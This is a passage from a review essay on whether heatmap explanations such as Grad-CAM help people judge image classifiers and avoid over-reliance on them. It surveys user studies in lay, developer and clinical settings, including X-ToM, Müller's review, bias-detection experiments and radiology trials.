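Another way to study over-reliance is to test whether people know when a model will fail. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a system that recognises body parts, poses and actions in photographs. Its measure, "justified trust", has two parts. Justified positive trust is the share of the system's successes that a person correctly predicts, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that the person correctly predicts. For example, if a system succeeds on 80 pictures and fails on 20, someone who expects it to succeed on all 100 has a positive score of 100% and a negative score of zero. The negative score matters more for over-reliance, since people can guard against the failures they foresee.

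The researchers randomly assigned 120 people from a university's psychology participant pool to three groups. The first group saw only the system's answers. The second also saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM and a closely related method. The third used X-ToM, a program that answers a user's questions by revealing parts of a blurred picture, selected using an estimate of what the user already understands. Everyone then looked at new pictures and predicted what the system would detect and what it would miss.

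People who saw heatmaps did no better on either kind of justified trust than people who saw only the answers. They also gave lower ratings when asked directly how much they relied on the system. The X-ToM group did significantly better than both. Akula and colleagues present these results only as graphs, and they were promoting X-ToM as an alternative to heatmaps. X-ToM's users also took part in a dialogue, so their advantage may have come partly from being more involved. None of this affects the comparison between heatmaps and plain answers.

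In a follow-up, *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed people 25 photographs with a classifier's answers, either with or without explanations. They then showed eight new photographs without answers or explanations and asked what the classifier would answer. On this forward-prediction test, people with no background in computer vision scored 21.4% without explanations, 29.2% with Grad-CAM and 46.1% with LIME. Guessing would have scored 6.6%. Each group had only 12 people, and the researchers report that Grad-CAM's advantage wasn't significant. They conclude that "attention map" explanations don't increase justified trust. But LIME also produces a heatmap, and its users scored more than twice as high as people without explanations, so the conclusion holds for only some heatmap methods.

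### Trust on paper and trust in practice

In the same study, people rated how much they trusted the classifier on a scale from 0 to 9. Those shown Grad-CAM gave lower ratings than those shown no explanations, although they were, if anything, slightly better at predicting its behavior. A researcher who used only these ratings would have concluded that Grad-CAM was worse than no explanation.

*Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) measured trust and behaviour in people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and in a group that saw none. Participants judged either whether a body shape was obese or whether a face looked drowsy. Beforehand, 129 people rated from 1 to 5 how well they could interpret the AI's decision from each heatmap. The researchers used these ratings to pick 50 maps that were easy to interpret and 50 that were hard for each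 task. Judging drowsiness was harder, and people did better than the AI on both tasks.

The analysis of the main experiment covered 209 new participants, who each judged 50 pictures. Some decided whether to delegate each picture to the AI before seeing its answer. Others saw the answer and then accepted or rejected it. After every ten pictures, participants filled in questionnaires on cognitive trust (whether the AI seemed reliable and competent) and emotional trust (whether it made them feel secure and comfortable).

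When people judged drowsiness and could see the AI's answers, displaying a heatmap had a negative estimated effect on both kinds of trust, and the loss was smaller the easier the map was to interpret. In the statistical analysis, each heatmap had an interpretability score from 1 to 5, and people who saw no heatmap got a score of 0. The estimated effect of displaying a heatmap therefore describes a map with a score of 0, which nobody saw, so it doesn't show that heatmaps reduce trust in general. The effect of a real map also includes the benefit of its score, and for a map that people found easy to read, the total could well be positive.

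Oddly, people with more cognitive trust in the AI delegated the drowsiness task to it less and accepted its answers less often. Maehigashi and colleagues had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and they suggest, speculatively, that people who thought well of it may have wanted to teach it. Each of the experiment's 24 combinations of conditions had only about nine participants. The analysis also treated five measurements from the same person as separate data points, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers didn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps caused over-reliance.

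A larger experiment, which didn't use image heatmaps, found a similar gap. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous ones. In a training phase, participants saw charts of how much each feature, such as size or colour, had contributed to a model's prediction. They then saw 20 new mushrooms without predictions or charts, and for each one they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to the model. Participants earned 15 points for a correct decision. For a wrong one, they lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other.

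By the end, most participants reported a tendency to trust the model, but they had delegated only 35% of the decisions. Almost nine in ten had said that they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. Their own decisions were wrong 44.8% of the time, and the model was wrong about 20% of the time. At those rates, a person in the group with the larger penalty would have gained 140 points by delegating all 20 decisions and lost about 58 by delegating none:

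$$16 \times 15 - 4 \times 25 = 140, \qquad 20 \times (0.552 \times 15 - 0.448 \times 25) \approx -58$$

The participants were relying on the model too little, even though they said they trusted it. A questionnaire could have suggested the opposite problem.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but that those in earlier studies were too much trouble to check. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Suppose a model is wrong one time in five, and the user loses 10 points for accepting a wrong answer. Checking that caught every error would save 2 points per answer on average, so it is worthwhile only if the effort feels like a loss of less than 2 points. If reading the explanation takes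 as much effort as doing the task, a sensible user may skip it and accept the answer.

In one study, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the AI's suggested exit. The other half also saw its route, drawn as a coloured line on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

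In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line made no difference to over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. Solving a large maze alone takes much more effort than following a line. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the benefit to appear in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the results only partly supported their theory. In further experiments, they changed how easy the explanation was to check, for example by replacing the line with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", or by using blue for the part of the route after the wall. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. Fok and Weld have likewise argued that explanations help people decide well only when they let people verify the AI's answer.

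Unlike a heatmap, the coloured line let viewers check the answer directly. A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and one that crosses a wall proves that the route is wrong. A red patch on a bird's wing doesn't show whether the label is right. To use it, the viewer has to know what the wing of that species looks like, and someone who knows that could probably have judged the label without the patch. The verification argument is therefore better at explaining why heatmaps often fail to reduce over-reliance than at showing how they could succeed. Heatmaps might reduce it when the hard part of the task is finding something that is easy to judge once found, such as a small crack in a large photograph, but the maze experiments didn't test this.

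Recent studies of other kinds of explanation fit the argument. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, but this difference was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people a little more willing to accept advice, but not measurably better at recognising bad advice.

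### Making users think before they accept

If users don't check, a designer can try to make them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people wait for the AI's answer or decide for themselves before they see it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong predictions but also made people less likely to follow correct ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who chose the version users preferred would tend to pick one that made them perform worse.

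This experiment did not test heatmaps either. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and the AI's explanations were about the ingredients. Forcing people to decide first might help with heatmaps, because someone who has already named the bird did so without the heatmap's influence. But it doesn't give people knowledge they lack, so those who can't tell two breeds of dog apart will still have little basis for questioning the model's answer.

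Greater confidence may also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of their switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Whether that helps depends on whether the confidence is deserved. Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate, but seeing the explanation raised only their confidence.

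A simpler remedy is to show the AI's confidence in its answer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), this made people significantly better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, while written explanations made no significant difference. However, everyone in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment saw a confidence score, and the group that saw nothing else still accepted 58.3% of the wrong dog labels. The researchers had deliberately included mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence, and on those the score encouraged people to accept the wrong label.

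## When do heatmaps help?

Most of the experiments on over-reliance asked people to judge a picture, for example whether a dog belonged to a particular breed, and heatmaps seldom made them better at it. Developers and safety inspectors also use heatmaps to judge the model itself, with more encouraging results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of both kinds from 52 publications, all using heatmaps from real image models. She counted only effects on people's performance, such as their accuracy or speed, and ignored their ratings of trust and satisfaction.

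### Benefits, costs and null results

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had heatmaps with people who had none. Some benefit appeared in 26 of these (55.3%), some drawback in 14 (29.8%) and some null result in 33 (70.2%). These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can fall into several categories. For example, a study would fall into all three if heatmaps made people more accurate on pictures the model gets wrong, made no difference to accuracy on pictures it gets right, and slowed people down on both.

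Müller warns that the percentages don't measure how strong or consistent an effect was. A study that found a large overall benefit but a small harm in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a harm. The 55% figure is therefore not the chance that a heatmap will help.

Many of the results are also shaky. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, even counting those that said a difference was significant without giving the numbers. Without such an analysis, a reader can't tell whether a small benefit was due to chance. Null results may be no more reliable, since a study with a dozen people per group will miss most modest effects. About half of the publications mainly presented a new technical method and added a user study, and the method's inventors presumably hoped for a good result. Müller deliberately included weak studies to cover as many situations as possible,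 and looked for patterns in when heatmaps helped.

### Judging the model or judging the image

The clearest pattern is that heatmaps helped more often when people were studying the model than when they were using it to classify images. The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for a bias. In 37 of the studies, people had to work out something about the model, such as what it would answer, whether it would be right or whether it relied on the wrong features. In 27, they had to classify images with the model's help. The other four studies included both kinds of task.

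Even when people study a model, heatmaps help with only some tasks. Müller describes three forward prediction experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022). Heatmaps helped in the experiment with huskies and wolves, where the model had a bias to discover. They also helped people learn how a model told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help people predict how a model would label two similar species of fox that it often confused. Müller thinks this is because the maps looked almost identical whether the model was right or wrong. Both species have their ears in the same place, so a red patch there fits either answer.

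For image classification, she found no convincing evidence that heatmaps helped, whether the pictures showed everyday objects or birds that few people can name. Heatmaps also didn't make experts more accurate when they looked for mines in sonar images. The few successes mostly came from studies that compared results with random guessing, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Results better than chance show that a heatmap contains some information, but not that it improves on what people would normally have.

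People studying a model usually benefited from heatmaps when the model's prediction was wrong. Yang and colleagues, cited by Müller, suggest that people expect pictures they find easy to be easy for a model too, and that a strange heatmap can correct this expectation. People classifying images benefited only when the prediction was right, because then the heatmap could direct them to the relevant part of the picture.

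Müller's distinction between image-focused and model-focused tasks is useful but imprecise. She counts a task as image-focused when people decide whether a word matches part of a picture, and as model-focused when they accept or reject a model's label, but she admits that the two tasks have the same structure. She also based her categories on the studies and their outcomes instead of fixing them in advance. The pattern is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that fits the existing evidence. Few experiments have tested it by giving the same people the same heatmaps for different tasks.

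### Similar pictures as a rival

The 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which 320 lay people judged a classifier's labels, is a good test of the pessimistic half of this pattern. The acceptance rates given earlier covered only ordinary photographs, but the table below gives accuracy on all the photographs, including those altered to fool the classifier.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
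|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM improved people's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points over no explanation and did about as well as a heatmap made without the classifier. The differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not significant. People who saw similar training pictures did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the heatmap made without the classifier.

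Every group that judged dogs scored lower than someone who rejected every label would have. The researchers used equal numbers of correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and altered photographs, and the classifier also got the altered ones wrong. About two thirds of the labels were therefore false, so rejecting them all would have scored around 67%. The participants couldn't have known the proportions, though, and most users of a real system would be right to expect fewer mistakes.

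The researchers therefore also estimated how accurate people would be on the unaltered photographs if each type appeared as often as it does in the full collection. They compared these estimates with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. This is the experiment's best evidence that heatmaps help with classification. However, the group with the uninformative heatmap also beat the rule by roughly 6 points or more, so at least some of the gain can't have come from information about the classifier. Pointing out the main object may help, or the results may differ simply because each group had only about 30 people.

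On the dog images, people who had only the confidence score or a heatmap were less accurate than the software's rule alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. Similar pictures raised people's accuracy to 82.9%, slightly above the rule.

Similar pictures can help because they give the viewer something to compare the photograph with. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a "lorikeet". The similar pictures showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a viewer could see that the label was wrong. Grad-CAM only highlighted the bird, as it often does whether the label is right or not. Everyone in the experiment had already seen three sample pictures of the category, so the advantage came from choosing pictures that resembled the photograph.

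Showing people similar pictures doesn't help if the pictures resemble the photograph too closely. For the altered dog photographs, the similar pictures often showed a breed nearly identical to the real one, and people accepted the wrong label. That is why similar pictures have one of the lowest scores in the dog column, although they did best on ordinary dogs at their usual frequencies.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps that cover the object well are more useful. They compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, which measure how well a heatmap agrees with a box that a person has drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and practically zero (−0.12 to 0.07) for the other combinations of heatmap method and photo set. People often answered correctly when the heatmap missed the object. The comparison is rather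 coarse, because only about two people judged each picture with each method. A picture's accuracy was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such noisy figures would weaken even a real correlation. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also did the ImageNet task. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time. Familiarity with Grad-CAM evidently didn't make it a powerful aid, but a sample of 11 is too small to establish much more. The 8.7-point gap isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold in a simple comparison of the two groups' averages, and no experts worked without an explanation as a baseline.

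### Finding a model's bad habits

Heatmaps should work much better for looking for biases. If a heatmap shows that a bird classifier responds to the sky, a person can see the problem without knowing anything about birds.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, first tested whether heatmaps reveal such a fault. They placed every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps correctly emphasised the background.

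They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound and others had a deliberate fault. The table gives the median rating for three of the five models.

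| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the heatmap methods, testers rated the model that relied on backgrounds two points lower than the sound model. With integrated gradients, the two models got the same median rating. Whichever method they saw, most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the background model highlighted areas they didn't expect, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a heatmap can reveal a fault without leading people to a reliable decision.

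Testers rejected the model trained with wrong labels more firmly, mostly because of its predictions and not its heatmaps. The heatmaps would have been a poor guide, because in a separate check, a network that had learned a picture's correct label and one that had learned a wrong label produced heatmaps of that picture that looked much alike.

All of these ratings come from people who saw heatmaps, so they don't show how the testers would have rated the models from the labels alone. Müller reports that a follow-up by Adebayo and others in 2022 found the same division between faults. Heatmaps made people's opinions of a model more realistic when it relied on a misleading feature, but not when the fault came from wrong labels, accidentally reset weights, or pictures unlike those in training. In those cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge by the labels. *Post hoc explanations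 may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, as the 2022 paper is titled, is more cautious than Müller's verdict that heatmaps are a valuable tool for finding such features. The two assessments are compatible, since Müller asks whether heatmaps improve people's judgement, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether people with heatmaps judge well enough to keep a faulty model off the market.

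Professional developers find heatmaps useful for forming and testing ideas about what a model relies on, according to two interview studies in Müller's review. One of these, by Balayn and colleagues (2022), also found that developers sometimes stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent one in a few pictures. A handful of heatmaps also can't show whether a fault affects the whole collection, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues had to count the men and women in their training data.

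A model without an obvious bias is harder to understand. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, made by a method that passes the network's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. They earned 50 pence for every correct prediction.

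People who saw heatmaps predicted the network's result correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer in 14. Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's scores, but these made no significant difference.

The gain seems to have come almost entirely from pictures that the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues give the accuracy for each type of picture, both for all participants and for those with heatmaps. Since the two groups were the same size, the figures for people without heatmaps follow:

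| New photographs | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Network missed the animal | 43.8% | about 30% |
| Network reported an absent animal | 49.2% | about 45% |
| Network found the animal | about 80% | about 79% |

This agrees with Müller's finding that heatmaps help people studying a model mainly when it is wrong. But the study used only four photographs of each kind of mistake, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support conclusions about the separate types. Even with heatmaps, people did no better than chance on the network's mistakes. Overall, participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs.

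The heatmaps also shifted people's attention toward features that a heatmap could mark, such as legs or an outline, and away from general properties such as contrast or the background. When participants listed the features they believed the network was sensitive to, the ones a heatmap could mark made up 83.9% of those named by people with heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people without. This shift helped if the network did rely on legs, but it may have led people away from the answer if the network had trouble with dark pictures, because brightness is a property of the whole picture.

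Heatmaps are also less useful when the network misses an animal. If it fails to find a horse, the heatmap for "horse" is usually almost blank, since there was little evidence to colour. The viewer learns that the network found too little evidence, but can't tell what evidence would have been enough.

### Adding what to where

One improvement is to tell people what the model found in the highlighted area. Some systems in Müller's review retrieve training pictures that contain what the model seems to have detected. Others generate an image of it, or list concepts such as "stripes" with a score for each. Heatmaps combined with such explanations were more helpful than plain heatmaps in all six publications that compared the two.

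In the wider set of 25 studies that compared plain heatmaps with extended versions or other explanations, plain heatmaps did worse in 76% and better in about 17%. Müller points out that inventors of a new method usually design the study to show it at its best, and choose a plain heatmap as the baseline. Plain heatmaps are therefore probably not as bad as the 76% suggests.

Research on mushroom picking is more even-handed because it compared existing methods with each other. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues showed some participants only an AI's classification of each mushroom, and showed others the classification with a heatmap-style explanation and example pictures. The group with explanations made better decisions, and their trust better matched the AI's performance. Because they saw both kinds of explanation,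 we can't tell from the result which one helped.

A second experiment, reported in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), tested Grad-CAM heatmaps, similar example pictures and named concepts from inside the network separately, showing each kind to different people. The 501 participants represented ordinary users of a mushroom app, for whom a wrong decision could be fatal. In general, the example pictures improved decisions the most, and Grad-CAM helped less than its popularity would suggest.

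Results varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a correct one. Humer and colleagues didn't test a combined explanation, so this experiment supports showing people what the AI is comparing the mushroom with, but not necessarily keeping the heatmap. It also makes it more likely that the example pictures caused most of the effect in the experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues.

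*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about a scanned page, such as which university is named on a letter. The explanation is part of how the model works. It first produces a heatmap of the parts relevant to the question, then uses the heatmap to draw a box around the predicted location of the answer. In the main version, software cuts out the box, enlarges it and passes only that piece to the part of the model that writes the answer. The box is therefore faithful in a way that an ordinary heatmap isn't, because the model can't take its answer from anywhere else on the page.

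The heatmap has less control over the answer but still affects it. When the researchers blanked out its relevant areas, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 33.5% to 28.1%. When they also removed the model's information about those areas, the share fell to 17.5%.

Seventeen people then evaluated 204 examples between them. They correctly identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. Assuming they accepted the other 9% of wrong answers, their sensitivity was about 2.5, compared with 0.15 on the same scale for people judging birds with Grad-CAM. In another part of the study, people who saw only the visual explanation answered the question correctly 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong.

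The boxes helped because a wrong answer usually came with a box in the wrong place. The model's box covered on average 70% of the area where the answer was printed when the model was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. Users can easily see by reading the boxed text that, for example, a postal address doesn't contain the name of a university. Participants also said that they would double-check an answer even if the evidence looked strong, with an average rating of 5.76 out of 7.

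Indrehus and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, so some of this success may come from people's own ability to read a page. The design also sacrifices some accuracy. On one large set of documents, the model gave exactly the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that gave no explanations and processed the page in finer detail. A user might reasonably prefer the more accurate model for routine work and the explainable one when a mistake would be serious enough to justify checking.

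### When location is enough

Müller's explanation for the mixed results is that a heatmap shows people where to look, so it helps when location is most of what they need to know. That is the case for the snow behind a wolf and the box on a scanned page, but not for estimating a person's age from a photograph. Most people already know that wrinkles matter but struggle to turn them into an age.

Chess is an unusual example of a task in which location matters. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced players heatmaps of the board to help them choose a move. One kind of map improved their play, but two others made it worse because they highlighted too few squares or too many. A heatmap for such a task has to be selective as well as correct, and the broad blobs that people readily accept on photographs might not be good enough.

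Heatmaps have also worked well for teaching. In two studies in the review, learners who saw heatmaps as feedback while practising telling similar categories apart did better on a later test. A beginner who doesn't know which part of a leaf to examine can learn it from a heatmap, then practise until the difference becomes familiar. This depends on the model being right about the leaf and on the two kinds of leaf differing visibly at that spot, and neither condition held for the confused foxes.

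A heatmap is most likely to help when the relevant feature is in a specific place, when viewers can interpret that feature once they see it, and when the map for a wrong answer looks different from the map for a right one. A person checking for bias also needs to know which features the model should use. For example, a red patch on a ruler beside a skin blemish will seem suspicious only to someone who knows that the ruler shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

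The evidence that a heatmap must also be accurate to help is surprisingly weak. In the studies Müller reviewed, distorting a heatmap usually made little difference to how well people did. She thinks this is because most of the tasks didn't depend on location. In a simulated quality inspection she ran with other colleagues, people did have to find something in a picture, and misplaced highlights left them worse off than no explanation. Misplaced highlights also did more harm than any other type of error the researchers tested.

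In older research on visual search, correct highlights consistently helped people find targets in inspection tasks such as screening luggage. Wrong highlights made people miss targets and report ones that weren't there.

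## How do doctors respond to heatmaps?

Doctors search images for targets much as luggage screeners do, so a misplaced highlight could mislead them too. But they know far more about X-rays than most people know about dog breeds. A doctor who can make the diagnosis unaided can reject a wrong answer whatever the heatmap looks like, and may also notice when it highlights something unrelated to the disease. In studies with clinicians, specialists often kept to their own diagnosis, but there is little evidence that heatmaps help clinicians recognise a biased model.

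### Heatmaps that pointed to the fault

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of whether such reviews work. They trained models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

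The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then three with an ordinary model and three with a biased one.

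Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Heatmaps therefore seemed to reduce the loss by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The study doesn't establish whether heatmaps protect clinicians from biased models, since they could have undone more than half of the harm or made it somewhat worse.

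The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study did much better with the wolf classifier, but they had studied machine learning, and snow is easy to recognise. Low bone density is subtle, and on a chest X-ray the ribs lie across the lungs, so a red patch meant to show bone could easily look like a patch on the lung. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", but medical training doesn't teach how a neural network might use a patient's bones to guess their age.

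The biased predictions made the clinicians considerably less accurate, even though they also had independent evidence from the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results. They were diagnosing patients in an online survey, though, and might have been more careful in person. They were also not radiologists, who might have recognised the highlighted bone more easily.

### Boxes that speed up agreement

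An AI can also give a wrong diagnosis with an explanation that looks sensible. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues published an experiment on this in *Radiology* in 2024. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that the form of an explanation can influence doctors without their noticing.

The experiment involved 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were still in specialist training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", an AI tool that supposedly performed about as well as experts. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

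Some physicians saw "local" explanations, which were boxes around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw "global" explanations, which were typical X-rays of the same disease with a note that the AI had found them similar to the patient's. The table gives the physicians' diagnostic accuracy and the average time they spent on the advice.

| Explanation | Accuracy, advice right | Accuracy, advice wrong | Time, advice right | Time, advice wrong |
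|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 seconds | 19.6 seconds |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes than with comparison X-rays. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Some X-rays were hard to diagnose even with correct advice. For example, physicians diagnosed a rib fracture only 64% of the time with a box and 46% of the time with a comparison X-ray. Because nobody read the X-rays without AI, we can't tell how many mistakes the wrong advice caused.

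The AI was right three quarters of the time, so the overall accuracy of physicians with boxes was about

$$0.75 \times 92.8\% + 0.25 \times 23.6\% \approx 75.5\%$$

Someone who accepted all the AI's advice would have scored 75%. By the same calculation, physicians with comparison X-rays scored 70.5%. The boxes were therefore the better explanation overall, but physicians who used them were hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

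The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly a physician agreed with the AI. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They interpret this as physicians relying on the AI without verifying its advice. However, looking at a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays, so some of the difference may reflect easier reading rather than less checking. The physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect.

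Radiologists drew these boxes neatly around plausible places. Real heatmaps are blurrier and often highlight odd areas, which might make doctors more cautious or more confused. The experiment therefore shows how doctors respond to a very plausible local explanation, not to typical Grad-CAM output.

### Specialists and generalists

The radiologists in that experiment seem to have been better than the other physicians at recognising wrong advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points less useful. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than comparison X-rays only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians more only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that high reported confidence easily swayed non-specialists, while specialists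 were especially sceptical of a comparison X-ray when the AI reported low confidence.

Other research also suggests that specialists benefit less from explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts didn't benefit significantly.

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) is a more detailed example and used real heatmaps. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists, and one was training to become one. The doctors read 1,796 images from 1,612 patients in three conditions: without help, with a chart of the AI's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap. The heatmaps used integrated gradients, a method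 that Taly had helped to invent. The table shows how well the doctors identified moderate or worse disease.

| What the doctors saw | Share of diseased eyes identified | Share of other eyes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Image and AI grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Image, AI grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 eyes, 100 of them with at least moderate disease, adding heatmaps to the grades would identify about one more diseased eye and produce about five more false alarms. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they agree with Sayres and colleagues' finding that assistance that included heatmaps made doctors more likely to choose exactly the right grade for patients with retinopathy and less likely to do so for patients without it. Perhaps highlights on healthy retinas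 encouraged doctors to see lesions that weren't there.

Another abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), is more favourable to heatmaps. It describes nine readers and 1,804 images. On eyes with disease, the readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time alone, 56.9% with the AI's grades and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The AI alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The heatmaps helped most when the AI was uncertain, when the image was poor, or when the eye had advanced disease with signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. In such cases, a doctor may just need to know where to look. For most images, however, the heatmaps gave no benefit beyond that of the grades.

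Medical Xpress (2019) reports that general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the AI when working alone and only matched it with its help, while retina specialists were about as accurate as the AI when working alone and began to exceed it with its help. One would expect this if specialists could catch some of the AI's errors and its help let them catch some of their own. The result doesn't show that heatmaps caused the improvement, because the specialists also had the grades.

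Both kinds of assistance made doctors more confident and slower. Reading times fell in all conditions as the experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the delay. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the study as showing that explanations could increase doctors' accuracy and confidence. This summary omits that doctors with heatmaps became less accurate on healthy eyes.

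### When the heatmap doesn't convince the specialist

Many specialists don't find heatmaps convincing. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 reporting radiographers in the UK, who have extra training that qualifies them to write diagnoses. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, first unaided, then with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally with the AI's verdict on whether anything was abnormal.

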